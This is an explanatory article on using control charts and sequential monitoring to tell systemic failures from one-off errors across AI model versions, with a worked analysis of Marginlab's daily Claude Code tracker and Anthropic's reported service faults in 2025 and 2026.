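# Telling systemic failures from one-off errors across AI model versions

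## Chance variation, real change and the control chart

Developers release artificial intelligence (AI) models in versions. A version, also called a snapshot or checkpoint, is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Successive versions from one developer under one name form a model family. Every version makes mistakes. Most also vary in how they answer the same question, because the software that runs a language model usually picks each word partly at random, so a mistake may appear on one attempt and not on the next.

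Suppose a model for lawyers cites a court case that does not exist. The developer releases a new version, and a few weeks later it invents a case too. An evaluator can explain the two errors in three ways. The model may invent cases at a very low, steady rate, say once in 50,000 answers, and two of these chance errors were noticed. Or the search tool that supplies the model with case law may have broken down. That would be a temporary fault, which has an identifiable cause, often outside the model's weights, and raises the error rate until somebody removes the cause. Or the model family may keep inventing cases at a rate that repeated testing confirms, which would be a systemic failure.

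The right response depends on the cause of the error. An engineer may be able to repair a search tool in an afternoon, while a systemic failure may require new training or a decision not to use the model for legal work. A chance error with a rate of one in 50,000 may require no action unless a single instance does great harm.

To tell whether an error is systemic, an evaluator needs to know its rate, which means knowing both how many incidents occurred and how many answers they came from. If the same request, run 300 times under the same conditions, produces no invented case, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would have no failures in 300 trials only about one time in twenty. An error that does not recur at a meaningful rate in such a test is a one-off error. What rate counts as meaningful depends on the harm the error does and cannot be determined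 statistically.

Manufacturers faced the same problem. In 1924, Walter Shewhart, who worked on the quality of telephone equipment in the Bell System, devised the control chart. The chart plots results over time, with limits that show the normal range of chance variation.

### Common and special causes

Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, starts with the example of handwriting. A person who tries to write the letter *a* identically many times will fail, because of the paper, the pencil and other causes too numerous to list in full. Yet the copies vary only within a certain range, which differs from writer to writer. Shewhart called a process "controlled" when past experience allows people to predict, at least within limits, how it will vary. A process that fails two times in three is therefore controlled in this sense if it keeps failing at that rate.

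Shewhart wrote of chance causes and assignable causes. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming later called them common causes and special causes, which are now the usual names. A common cause is a source of variation that is inherent in the process and always present, while a special cause is not normally present and an investigator can trace it.

An error that recurs at a steady rate is common-cause variation. The results stay inside the control limits as long as the process stays the same, and only a change to the system removes the error. Deming's *Statisticians Report to Management* (1972) describes common causes as "faults of the system", which remain until somebody removes them. People often reverse this distinction, assuming that a recurring mistake must have a special cause and that common causes account only for the occasional accident.

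Deming used to demonstrate this with beads. James R. Martin of the University of South Florida describes the equipment as a box of 4,000 wooden beads, 800 of them red, and a paddle with fifty hollows. Six volunteers take turns dipping the paddle, trying to bring up only white beads. An average dip brings up ten red ones. By the formula in the next part of this section, chance alone can produce anything from 2 to 18, so a volunteer with 5 red beads and one with 15 have worked equally well. SPC for Excel's *The Red Bead Experiment*, from a firm that sells charting software, reports a seminar in which every point fell inside the limits. Warnings and bonuses do not change the count, because the volunteers cannot control what is in the box.

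An AI model's steady failure rate is like the share of red beads. It comes from the training data, the training method and the product around the model, so attention to single wrong answers will not lower it. Deming judged in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) that losses from the system outweigh those from special causes. His judgment rests on his consulting experience and gives no figure for AI, but it is a reason not to dismiss an error just because the chart shows nothing unusual.

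A rare chance error and a long-standing systemic failure therefore look alike on a control chart. Both are common-cause variation and stay inside the limits, but they differ in how often they happen and how much that matters. Temporary faults are special causes. A systemic failure that arrives with a new version is harder to classify. It is a special cause at first, because something in the making of that version introduced it, and the results may jump outside the old limits. If later versions keep the error, it becomes part of the system, and a chart that starts from those versions will show a stable process with a higher failure rate.

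### The p-chart

Where each trial simply passes or fails, engineers use a p-chart, a control chart for the share of trials that fail. The evaluator runs n trials on each version and works out p̄, the share of failures in all the earlier results taken together. This is the centre line. The limits, which the British health trust ELFT sets out in its *P Chart Formulas* (2017), lie on either side of it:

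limits = p̄ ± 3√(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the share of failures in n independent trials and the true rate. If the calculated lower limit is negative, the chart has no lower limit.

In an invented example, an evaluator gives the same 500 prompts to each of four versions and counts one type of error. The versions fail 10, 12, 9 and 11 times, a total of 42 failures in 2,000 trials, so p̄ is 2.1%. The standard error is √(0.021 × 0.979/500), or 0.64 percentage points, and the limits are 0.2% and 4.0%. A version with 1 to 20 failures is within these limits. These four results are the baseline, the earlier results from which the evaluator calculates the centre line and the limits.

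A fifth version with 17 failures would be inside the limits, although a careless report could make it sound alarming because 17 is over 50% more than the fourth version's 11. A fifth version with 24 failures, or 4.8%, would be outside the limits. If the true rate were still 2.1%, 24 or more failures would occur in only about one in 5,000 tests, so the evaluator would have good reason to look for a change.

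The chart does not identify the cause. An easy next step is to rerun the 500 prompts on the fourth and fifth versions on the same day. If both now fail about 24 times, something outside the two versions has probably changed, perhaps the test itself. If the fifth version drops back to about 11 failures, the most likely explanation is a temporary fault that has since gone, though the one-in-5,000 accident remains possible. If the fifth stays near 24 and the fourth near 11, the change is in the new version, and tests of the sixth and seventh will show whether it persists.

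How well a chart can detect a real change depends heavily on the number of trials. In the table, the centre line stays at 2.1% and a new version's true failure rate is assumed to have doubled to 4.2%.

| Trials per version | Upper limit | Failures needed for a signal | Chance that one test detects the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4% | 7 | 13% |
| 500 | 4.0% | 21 | 53% |
| 2,000 | 3.1% | 62 | over 99% |

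With 500 prompts, the evaluator would miss a doubling almost half the time. Unless the test was large, a result inside the limits is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Shewhart's inspection figures show the effect of sample size. For one type of telephone apparatus, inspectors examined about 480 pieces a month and found 1.1% of them defective over a year, with peaks of 3.0% in May and 2.8% in October. For another type, they examined about 150 pieces a month and found just under 1% defective, with peaks of 3.0% in February and 2.8% in November. Although the peaks are almost identical, the formula gives an upper limit for an average month of near 2.5% for the first apparatus and 3.3% for the second, and only the first gave Shewhart grounds to look for an assignable cause.

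Setting the limits at three standard errors is a convention. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024) cite two justifications for it in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*. A general inequality guarantees that a stable process will put at most about 11% of its points outside these limits, whatever the distribution of its results. If the results follow the normal curve, the share is only about 0.3%. In the invented example, an unchanged model would cross the upper limit about once in 400 tests.

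Shewhart thought that theory alone could not justify the control limits and looked for evidence that they worked. Bell engineers tried them on about thirty kinds of telephone parts that factories made by the million. In 1923–24 the parts were 68% in control and 1.4% of them were defective. By 1926, after the engineers had found causes for points outside the limits, the parts were 84% in control and 0.8% were defective. A trial of a new insulating material tested whether looking for causes is a waste of effort when the points are inside the limits. The first 204 measurements, averaged in groups of four, gave several points outside the limits, and researchers found and removed several causes. The next series stayed inside. Because the material was important, they kept searching, but found no more causes. One material is weak support for a general rule, but AI evaluators would need to gather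 this kind of evidence for their own charts.

### Setting up, monitoring and capability

Zwetsloot and colleagues separate setting up a control chart (Phase I) from the monitoring that follows (Phase II). In Phase I, engineers check a fixed set of past results for outliers, remove those they can trace to a special cause, and calculate limits from the rest. In Phase II, they compare each new result with those limits. They also need a maintenance routine, because processes change and old limits go out of date.

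The two phases are easy to confuse when there are few versions. Suppose the fifth version in the invented example had failed 23 times, a rate of 4.6%. That is a clear signal against limits calculated from the first four versions. But if the evaluator first includes the fifth version in the average, the suspect result raises the limit used to judge it. The average, p̄, rises to 2.6% and the upper limit to 4.7%, so the result passes as normal.

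Small, lasting changes can stay inside the limits for a long time, so engineers add run rules, which look for patterns across several points. *Using Quality Improvement Methodology to Standardize Doppler Acquisition*, from a children's heart-scanning laboratory, gives two common rules and the probability of each pattern occurring by chance: six points in a row all rising or all falling (0.28%), and eight or more in a row on one side of the centre line (0.78%). Each added rule catches more real changes but also raises more false alarms, which shortens the average run length, the mean number of points before a false alarm. The evaluator should choose the rules before seeing the data. A family with five versions has too few points for either rule, so run rules are better suited to a daily or weekly test of one model. Charts that accumulate evidence from successive results are also better suited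 to such tests. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend running one of these beside a Shewhart chart, which is better at catching large or brief changes.

A steady failure rate may still be too high. To judge whether it is acceptable, the evaluator compares it with a specification limit, the highest failure rate that users or regulators will accept. This limit does not depend on the data, whereas control limits are calculated from the data alone. Deming argued in *Probability as a Basis for Action* (1975) that a standard of safety or performance means nothing for business or law until it is defined in statistical terms. He gave the example of a blanket labelled "50% wool". The label does not specify whether half of each blanket is wool or half of a month's production, or which method of analysis to use. "Fewer than 1% harmful answers" is just as vague until someone specifies the prompts, the number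 of trials and the grading method.

Process capability is how well a stable process meets its specification limit. The process must be stable because the average failure rate of an unstable one can mislead. If a service fails 1% of the time on ten days and 12% of the time on the eleventh, when a server is faulty, its average failure rate is 2%, which satisfies a specification limit of 3%. But the service did not run at 2% on any of those days, and the average doesn't reliably predict the rate on the twelfth. The evaluator has to find the special cause before asking whether the remaining rate is good enough. People overlook the reverse case, in which a stable process fails to meet its limit. If the specification limit in the invented example were 1%, all four baseline versions would exceed it even though the chart showed a steady process.

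Very large tests can flag changes that few users would notice. With 100,000 graded answers per version, the limits would narrow to 1.96% and 2.24%, so a rise to 2.3% would be a signal. Zwetsloot and colleagues advise wider limits for processes that comfortably meet their requirements, so that a signal indicates a change of some practical importance.

### Tampering

An evaluator or developer can mistake common-cause variation for the effect of a special cause, or mistake the effect of a special cause for ordinary variation. Deming called acting on the first mistake tampering, and used a funnel experiment to show the harm it does. Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* describes the experiment for business students. Someone drops a marble through a funnel aimed at a target and marks where it stops. Under Rule 1, the funnel stays still. Under Rule 2, the operator corrects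 after every drop, so if the marble stops three inches to the left of the target, the operator moves the funnel three inches to the right of its last position.

Rule 2 doubles the variance, although it sounds sensible. Call the random error of one drop e₁ and that of the next e₂. After the first drop, the operator moves the funnel by −e₁ to cancel an error that would not have carried over to the next drop. The second marble therefore lands at e₂ − e₁. Because the two errors are independent, their variances add, giving twice the variance of e₂ alone. The typical miss grows by a factor of the square root of two, or about 41%. In Reshef's table of fifteen drops, the results range from −5 to 5 with the funnel still and from −10 to 7 under Rule 2.

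In a classroom exercise described in *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation*, Shraim (2018) had students try something similar with a toy catapult. When they left the settings alone, the gap between the control limits was 11.1 inches. When they could adjust the catapult to hit a target of 80 inches, the gap widened to 28.1 inches. They then stopped aiming and instead held the catapult steady and released it the same way each time, which reduced the gap to 8.9 inches. Practice may explain part of the final improvement, as Shraim acknowledges, but it cannot explain why the gap was widest in the middle stage.

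AI developers can overreact to chance variation by editing the system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer places ahead of every conversation. Adding a sentence to it takes minutes. Suppose a team whose product fails at a steady 2.1% adds a sentence after each incident. The team will probably come to believe that its patches work, because it acts after bad weeks, and in a stable process a better week usually follows a bad one whether or not anyone intervenes. Each new sentence also applies to the 98% of conversations that were going well, and may spoil some of them.

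The likeness is imperfect because a patch is not an equal and opposite correction, so the variance may not double, and some patches will help. But a team that responds to single results cannot tell the helpful patches from the harmful ones. If it instead collects several months of incidents, finds a pattern behind most of them, changes the prompt once and runs the full test before and after, it has changed the system and can see whether the failure rate changed. The team can still block a dangerous output immediately, and wait for more data before concluding anything about the model.

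Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, pointed out that the conditions under which active correction makes things worse seldom occur in continuous-process industries, where automatic control had worked very well for decades. The funnel's errors are independent, so the last miss doesn't help predict the next one. In a chemical plant, a temperature that is too high now will usually still be too high in ten minutes, so correcting it removes an error that would have continued. Errors from a faulty server also tend to persist, so it is right to act on them promptly. The funnel's lesson applies to processes already shown to be stable.

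### Assumptions that AI testing strains

The p-chart formula assumes that the trials are independent. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) treats the monitoring of deployed language models as a problem of statistical process control, but warns that their outputs depend on one another because earlier prompts, tool results and user reactions all shape what comes next. Even the results from a plain list of test questions can be dependent. Suppose the 500 prompts in the invented example are really 100 situations, each worded five ways, with a correlation of 0.5 between the wordings of one situation, so that they tend to fail together. The 500 trials then carry about as much information as 167 independent ones. The upper limit rises from 4.0% to 5.4%, so 24 failures are no longer a signal.

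Reusing one set of prompts can also cause the opposite error. If ten prompts always fail and 490 never do, an unchanged model will have ten failures every time. The formula would still allow 19, so nine new failures could go unnoticed. Recording which prompts failed, as well as how many, guards against this.

Shewhart's method also assumes that the process stays the same unless something disturbs it. A factory uses the same machines from month to month, but a developer may change the data, the training method and the size of the model between versions, so a chart across versions may treat several processes as one. Within a single version the weights stay fixed, but the product around them can change. Xie lists the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy among the things that may change after release. A change in behaviour between versions, or behind an unchanged model name, is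 called version drift. Drift behind an unchanged name is harder to chart because an outsider may not know when the change happened. Xie adds that after a real change, the evaluator may have to replace the old guarantees with new ones.

The way answers are graded also has to stay the same between tests. Evaluators often use a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's answers, and may replace the judge between tests. In the invented example, a new judge that wrongly failed 3% of sound answers would add about 15 failures to the usual 10 or 11 and push an unchanged model past the upper limit. Zwetsloot and colleagues place the check on the measuring system before any charting begins. An AI evaluator could do this with a null test, which compares an unchanged model with itself to show how much apparent change is noise. Grading one set of stored answers with both the old and the new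 judge would show how much of the change comes from the judge.

Lastly, the limits are only as good as the baseline used to set them. According to Zwetsloot and colleagues, the samples needed for a chart to perform as if the true rate were known are usually too large to be practical. The 42 failures in the example are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.6% to 2.8%. At 2.8%, the upper limit would be 5.0%, and the fifth version's 24 failures (4.8%) would lie inside it. A direct comparison of 24 in 500 with 42 in 2,000, which allows for the uncertainty in both figures, still puts them 3.4 standard errors apart, so the fifth version's result still counts as a signal. That conclusion would be much less secure with two earlier versions instead of four, and many model families have no more than two.

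## A daily outside test of Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which lets a Claude model read and edit a user's files and run commands until a programming task is finished. Users often complain that it has become worse since a model's release, but few repeat the same task under the same conditions, so their complaints don't show how often it fails. In January 2026, a company called Marginlab published a tracker that measures its failure rate.

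Every day Marginlab runs the newest release of Claude Code, with Anthropic's best available model, on 50 programming tasks and reports the share it solves. Marginlab says it has no affiliation with the developers of frontier models, according to a description quoted by qwesr123 in *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*. Marginlab started the tracker after Anthropic's September 2025 account of faults in Claude. The tasks come from Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, a set of 1,865 problems from 41 code repositories. Software tests check each solution, so there is no judge model whose standards could drift.

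Marginlab calls its 50 tasks a "curated, contamination-resistant subset", meaning that the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The tasks are probably the same every day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, an article about a later version of the tracker, describes it as using fixed task subsets, and a co-author of SWE-bench, an earlier benchmark of the same kind, also thought the tracker used a single subset of 50.

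### The January alert

At the end of January, when the model was Claude Opus 4.5, Marginlab's dashboard showed a baseline pass rate of 58%. The pass rate was 50% on one day and averaged 54% across the 655 runs of the previous 30 days. Marginlab marked the 30-day drop as statistically significant. The site frontpage reproduces the long argument this news set off on Hacker News, a programmers' forum.

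A p-chart works for passes as well as failures. With a centre line of 58% and 50 trials, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/50), or 7.0 percentage points. The three-sigma limits are therefore 37% and 79%, so any day with 19 to 39 solved tasks is within them. Claude Code solved 25 tasks on the 50% day, 1.1 standard errors below the centre line. An unchanged agent would score that low or lower on about one day in six.

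The 30-day figure is harder to dismiss. For 655 runs the standard error is 1.9 points, so a drop of four points is 2.1 standard errors. That is just over the 1.96 standard errors, or 3.8 points, needed for significance at the 5% level. But 54% is well within the three-sigma limits for 655 runs, which are 52.2% and 63.8%.

The two rules give different results because they are designed to limit different mistakes. The 5% test suits a single comparison planned in advance. It allows one false alarm in twenty to keep a fair chance of detecting a real change. The three-sigma rule is for a chart that people will watch indefinitely. It cuts false alarms to about one point in 370 but misses more real changes. If the true pass rate had fallen to exactly 54%, a sample of 655 runs would show a significant drop at the 5% level about 54% of the time and cross the three-sigma limit about 18% of the time.

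Marginlab applies the 5% test to daily, weekly and monthly results. Even if the agent never changes, the daily test has a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 30 days (1 − 0.95³⁰). With three-sigma limits, the chance is about 8%. Marginlab also recalculates the monthly figure as new runs come in, so it has many chances to cross the line by luck, and readers notice when it does. Statisticians call this optional stopping. Where it arises with language models, Xie recommends "anytime-valid" methods, because these methods' error rates hold however often somebody looks at the data.

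### An uncertain baseline

All these calculations treat 58% as the exact long-run pass rate, although it is an estimate from a limited number of runs. One commenter in the frontpage thread objected to Marginlab's method for this reason. The commenter said the company seemed to check whether the new value fell outside an interval around the old one, when it should have calculated the uncertainty of the difference between them. Another asked why 58% was the baseline.

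If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the standard error of the difference would be 2.7 points, and a four-point drop would be only 1.5 standard errors, too small to meet either rule. If the tests ignored the baseline's uncertainty, the 5% test would raise a false alarm 17% of the time, and the three-sigma rule would do so 3.4% of the time instead of 0.3%. For the four-point drop to pass a 5% test that accounts for this uncertainty, the baseline would need roughly 6,000 runs, or four months of daily tests.

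Marginlab is unlikely to have had that many. Its graph began on 8 January, about three weeks before the alert, although Opus 4.5 had been available since late November. One commenter suspected the company of picking a high starting point to make the decline look worse. Another offered the more ordinary explanation that testing may have begun on that date. At 50 tasks a day, three weeks of testing would have made over 1,000 runs, but the dashboard counted 655, so Marginlab must have run fewer than 50 tasks, or none, on some days.

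The thresholds on the later version of the dashboard raise a similar doubt, because they seem somewhat too easy to cross. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change had to reach 13.8 points to count as significant with 50 runs, 4.8 points with 350 and 2.3 points with 1,400. The formula gives 13.8 points for 50 runs if the pass rate is near 56% and the baseline is perfectly known. Under the same assumptions, it gives 5.2 points for 350 runs and 2.6 for 1,400, and any allowance for an uncertain baseline would raise these thresholds further.

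### How many runs a small drop needs

An evaluator can work out in advance how large a test has to be. The usual target is 80% power, which means that a real drop of the chosen size would set off the alarm four times in five. With a known baseline p₀ and a lower true rate p₁, the number of runs is approximately:

n = [z√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here z is 1.96 for the 5% test and 3 for the three-sigma rule, and 0.84 is the normal quantile for 80% power. The table applies the formula to a baseline of 58%. The last column gives the size of each sample when the evaluator must also measure the baseline.

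| True drop | 5% test, known baseline | Three-sigma rule, known baseline | 5% test, measured baseline (runs in each sample) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 300 | 570 | 600 |
| 4 points | 1,200 | 2,260 | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 4,800 | 9,000 | 9,600 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many runs. At 50 runs a day, Marginlab would need 24 days to reach 1,200 and 48 days to reach 2,400, by which time Anthropic may well have released a new model.

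The SWE-bench co-author, who posts as ofirpress, made much the same criticism in the frontpage thread. With 50 tasks run once a day, much of the movement in the score could be chance. The co-author would instead run 300 tasks five or ten times a day and average the scores. Those 1,500 to 3,000 runs would be enough to detect a four-point drop from a known baseline within a day. The obstacle is the price, which would be at least $3,000 a day at Anthropic's per-use rates, based on Marginlab's estimate of $100 to $150 for its 50 daily runs. Marginlab used a $200 monthly subscription instead of paying those rates.

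The co-author added that overloaded servers could explain some of the variation. Other commenters replied that users want to know when that happens. If answers get worse when the servers are busy, averaging over the day hides a real fault. Running the same tasks at several fixed hours and charting each hour separately would reveal it, and also test the popular theory that Claude gets worse in the American afternoon. Anthropic has said it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

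### Charts that accumulate evidence

A daily chart with three-sigma limits is slow to detect small, lasting drops because it tests each point separately. A good chart has a long mean time to a false alarm, called the average run length, and a short mean time to detection after a real change.

For an agent with a stable 58% pass rate, a daily three-sigma chart gives a false alarm about every 370 days on average. If the pass rate falls to 54%, the chart takes about 130 days to signal the drop. A daily test at the 5% level takes only 11 days, but it also gives a false alarm every 20 days on average, so its alarms are weak evidence of a real drop.

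A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of the shortfalls. The evaluator first picks the smallest drop worth detecting, here four points, and subtracts half of it from each day's shortfall as an allowance for noise:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (58 − xₜ) − 2)

In this formula, xₜ is the day's pass rate in per cent. A day at 50% adds six points to the total, a day at 54% adds two, and a day at 60% subtracts four. The total never goes below zero, so a long run of good days cannot hide a later decline. While the true rate stays at 58%, the total drifts back towards zero. If the rate falls to 54%, the total climbs by about two points a day on average until it crosses the alarm line.

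With the alarm line at 51 points and a matching total for improvements, this chart has an average run length of about 370 days when nothing has changed, the same as the three-sigma chart. It detects the fall to 54% in about 24 days.

| Daily method, 50 runs a day | Mean time to a false alarm | Mean time to detect a fall from 58% to 54% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test | 20 days | 11 days |
| Three-sigma limits | 370 days | 130 days |
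| CUSUM | 370 days | 24 days |

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives a similar result to a CUSUM. Each day's plotted value is, for example, 10% of today's pass rate plus 90% of yesterday's plotted value. Today's result therefore gets a weight of 10%, yesterday's 9%, the day before's 8.1%, and so on. The averaging shrinks the day-to-day standard deviation from 7.0 points to 1.6, so limits at about 54% and 62% are wide enough to keep false alarms as rare as on the three-sigma chart. Many people find an EWMA easier to read than a CUSUM because the plotted value is still a pass rate. Both need an accurate baseline, perhaps more than a Shewhart chart does. If the true long-run rate were 55% and the evaluator had set the centre line at 58%, a CUSUM would add up the error each day and eventually signal a change that never happened.

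Xie puts such charts at the centre of a case for monitoring language models after release. A test before release cannot show whether the system stays acceptable afterwards. In Xie's general form, the evaluator gives each interaction a score Z and raises an alarm at the time

τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b}

which is the first moment at which a statistic W, calculated from all the scores so far, exceeds a threshold b. The CUSUM total is one choice of W. A higher b gives fewer false alarms and slower detection, and no choice of b improves both. The score could be a user's correction, a refusal or an error rate for one group of users, so the method is not confined to benchmarks with right answers. Xie also wants a decision about what follows an alarm, such as human review, a return to an older system or the suspension of one feature. The article is an argument with a mathematical framework,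 and it tests none of this on a deployed model.

### Fixed tasks

The 7.0-point standard error would be right if Marginlab drew new tasks at random every day. If it repeats the same tasks, the ordinary formula gives limits that are too wide, as it did in the previous section for the ten prompts that always fail.

Suppose that Claude Code always solves 20 of the 50 tasks, never solves 15, and solves each of the remaining 15 with a probability of 60%. The mean is 20 + 9 = 29 tasks, or 58%. Only the last 15 tasks vary from day to day. Their variance is 15 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 3.6, so the standard deviation is 1.9 tasks, or 3.8 points. In general, for fixed tasks with separate success probabilities pᵢ, it is:

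standard deviation = √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

This is never larger than the ordinary formula's result, and the two are equal only when all the tasks are equally hard. In the example, the three-sigma limits narrow from 37–79% to 47–69%. The 50% day is still within the limits, but a day that bad would now occur about once a month instead of once a week. The 655 runs amount to 13 passes through the set, with a standard error of 1.05 points, so the four-point drop becomes 3.8 standard errors and exceeds the three-sigma limit. If the baseline also came from 655 runs, the drop would be 2.7 standard errors. A CUSUM set up for the smaller variation would detect the drop in about nine days.

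The same published percentages can therefore be weak or strong evidence of a decline, depending on how the successes are spread over the tasks. The split in the example is invented, and nobody can calculate the real one unless Marginlab publishes results for each task. But a slow server or a faulty release can weaken the evidence, because it affects many tasks at once and shifts the whole day's rate. If such disturbances typically moved each day's rate by three points, the drop in the example would be 3.0 standard errors instead of 3.8. It is safest to calculate the standard deviation from the daily results over a baseline period with no known faults, and to use the formula only as a check.

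Fixed tasks make it easier to detect that an agent has changed, but they don't show how far the change extends beyond those tasks. The LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill* examined Terminal-Bench 2.0, which gives each agent at least five tries at each of 89 tasks. When the analysis treated these tasks as a sample from a larger population, 24 of 25 neighbouring places in the ranking differed by no more than noise. More tries at the same tasks would not settle the order, because the uncertainty comes largely from the choice of tasks. Similarly, Marginlab could be very sure of a drop on its 50 tasks and still know little about how large the drop is in other people's code.

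### What repeating each question reveals

An agent can average 58% by failing the same 21 tasks every day or a different 21 each day. To separate systemic failures from one-off errors, an evaluator mainly needs to know which of these happened, and the only way to find out is to repeat each task and record the result of every run separately.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, did this on a large scale at Google. They gave 18 models 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, and ran every prompt six times. If a model answers a prompt correctly c times out of six, its ordinary accuracy on that prompt is c/6. Two further measures imagine drawing four of the six answers at random. One is the chance that at least one of the four is right, and the other is the chance that all four are:

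pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to choose four answers from six. If five of the six answers to a prompt are correct, accuracy is 83%. Four answers chosen at random then have a 100% chance of including at least one correct answer, but only a 33% chance of all being correct.

Two OpenAI models had similar average accuracy, 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, but differed in consistency. Astra's chance of at least one success in four attempts was 97.9% and its chance of four successes was 97.5%, so nearly all its failures came from prompts that it failed every time. Sol's chances were 98.4% and 95.8%, so it could solve slightly more of the prompts than Astra, but less dependably. Astra's results in a daily test on these prompts would hardly fluctuate, and a p-chart with the ordinary formula would have limits far too wide for them.

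The prompts came in families of four, with a first version and three variants that changed some details. The researchers' strictest measure required a model to answer all four correctly in four tries each. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall on this measure came from prompts that a model failed six times out of six, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes passed. Six straight failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 39%, so they don't prove that a model will always fail, but these prompts deserve more trials.

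Persistent failure on one prompt did not reliably predict failure on its variants. Among the best 12 models, most families with any failure had failures in only one of the four prompts. The correlation within families was between 0.09 and 0.20, well below the 0.5 assumed for reworded prompts in the previous section's invented example. By the same arithmetic, the 544 prompts carry about as much information as 340 to 430 independent ones. An evaluator who finds one task that Claude Code always fails has found a repeatable failure but has not shown that it belongs to a wider error type, because the cause may be some detail of that task. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failed answers, compared with 11 across the other three prompts.

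Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in their trial panel had failed, so their failure rates are higher than everyday use would produce. The split between constant and occasional failures may also differ on ordinary questions, and especially on long programming tasks, where an agent takes many steps and has more chances to go wrong.

They also recorded how each answer failed. Of 5,823 failures, 95% were wrong answers, 3% were refusals and 2% were answers cut off at the length limit. Errors in the testing software caused only five. Marginlab's pass rate combines all these kinds of failure, although the later dashboard also shows running time, cost, tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and the number of tool calls. A lower pass rate and a jump in tool calls would suggest that the agent is repeating steps without making progress. Longer running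 times with the same number of tokens would suggest slow servers.

### The fault of 26 to 28 January

Claude Code runs the model inside a harness, the software that gives it instructions and files and carries out its commands. During the Hacker News argument, Thariq, a member of the Claude Code team, posted a notice in the thread, which frontpage reproduces. According to the notice, a change on 26 January introduced a harness fault, and Anthropic rolled the change back on 28 January, as soon as it found the problem. Thariq later added that Anthropic does test for such degradation and had since added tests for this fault, but that harnesses are hard to evaluate because people use them for so many kinds of work.

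This temporary fault could explain a bad day or two in late January, but it is much less likely to explain the whole 30-day decline. It was present for at most three daily tests, or 150 of the 655 runs. To lower the average across all 655 from 58% to 54%, it would have to have made about 26 more runs fail, which means a pass rate near 40% on those three days. The only daily pass rate in the alert was 50%. If all three days had been that low, the fault would account for 1.8 of the four percentage points.

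The other 505 runs would then average about 55%. That is 1.3 standard errors below the baseline by the ordinary formula, which is well within chance, so a short fault plus some bad luck would be enough to explain the alert. The gap is 2.4 standard errors with the invented split of fixed tasks, in which case something else might have been wrong earlier in the month. One commenter reported that Claude Code had begun to rewrite plans before 26 January, but a single recollection is weak evidence. The figures can be explained without a change in Opus 4.5 itself.

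The daily chart would probably have missed even the larger fault, because a daily score of 40% is inside the three-sigma limits of 37% and 79%. The tracker also could not have identified the cause, because Marginlab always installs the latest release of Claude Code. The results therefore reflect what users get, but they mix changes in the harness with changes in the model and the servers.

Marginlab could distinguish harness faults from model or server faults by running an older release of Claude Code on the same 50 tasks and the same day as the newest one, as long as the older release still works. A drop in both scores would point to the model or the servers, while a drop in only the newest release's score would point to the harness. If scores varied from day to day as much as in the fixed-task example, the difference between the two releases would have a standard deviation of 5.4 points.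 Detecting a lasting gap of four points with 80% power would then take about two weeks. A harness fault large enough to cause all of January's decline would open a gap of 17 or 18 points, which would usually be visible on the first day.

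## Two waves of complaints about Claude's quality, 2025 and 2026

The Claude Code fault of January 2026 lasted two days, but two other declines in Claude's quality went on for weeks. Anthropic eventually traced each decline to three separate, overlapping causes, none of them in the models' weights. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of the decline in August and September 2025, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers the one in March and April 2026.

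| Cause | Active | Versions affected | What users noticed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August to 4 September 2025 (18 September on Amazon's cloud) | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers, often for a whole conversation | Corrected routing |
| Corrupted output | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Sonnet 4; Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, syntax errors in code | Rollback, new test for stray characters |
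| Compiler fault | 25 August to 12 September 2025 | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | A prompt that worked once and failed the next time | Rollback, more exact calculation |
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Claude Code seemed less intelligent | Old default restored |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools | Fix in Claude Code 2.1.101 |
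| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Worse code | Instruction removed in Claude Code 2.1.116 |

### The server faults of 2025

The routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming service that would accept a million tokens at once. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests across its servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and the share of requests affected reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August.

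About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A small share of misrouted requests can affect many users because each user sends many requests. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted independently, a user who sends 45 has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. In fact the routing was "sticky", so after one request went to a wrong server, follow-up messages usually went there too. Some users could therefore get repeated bad answers while others noticed no problem.

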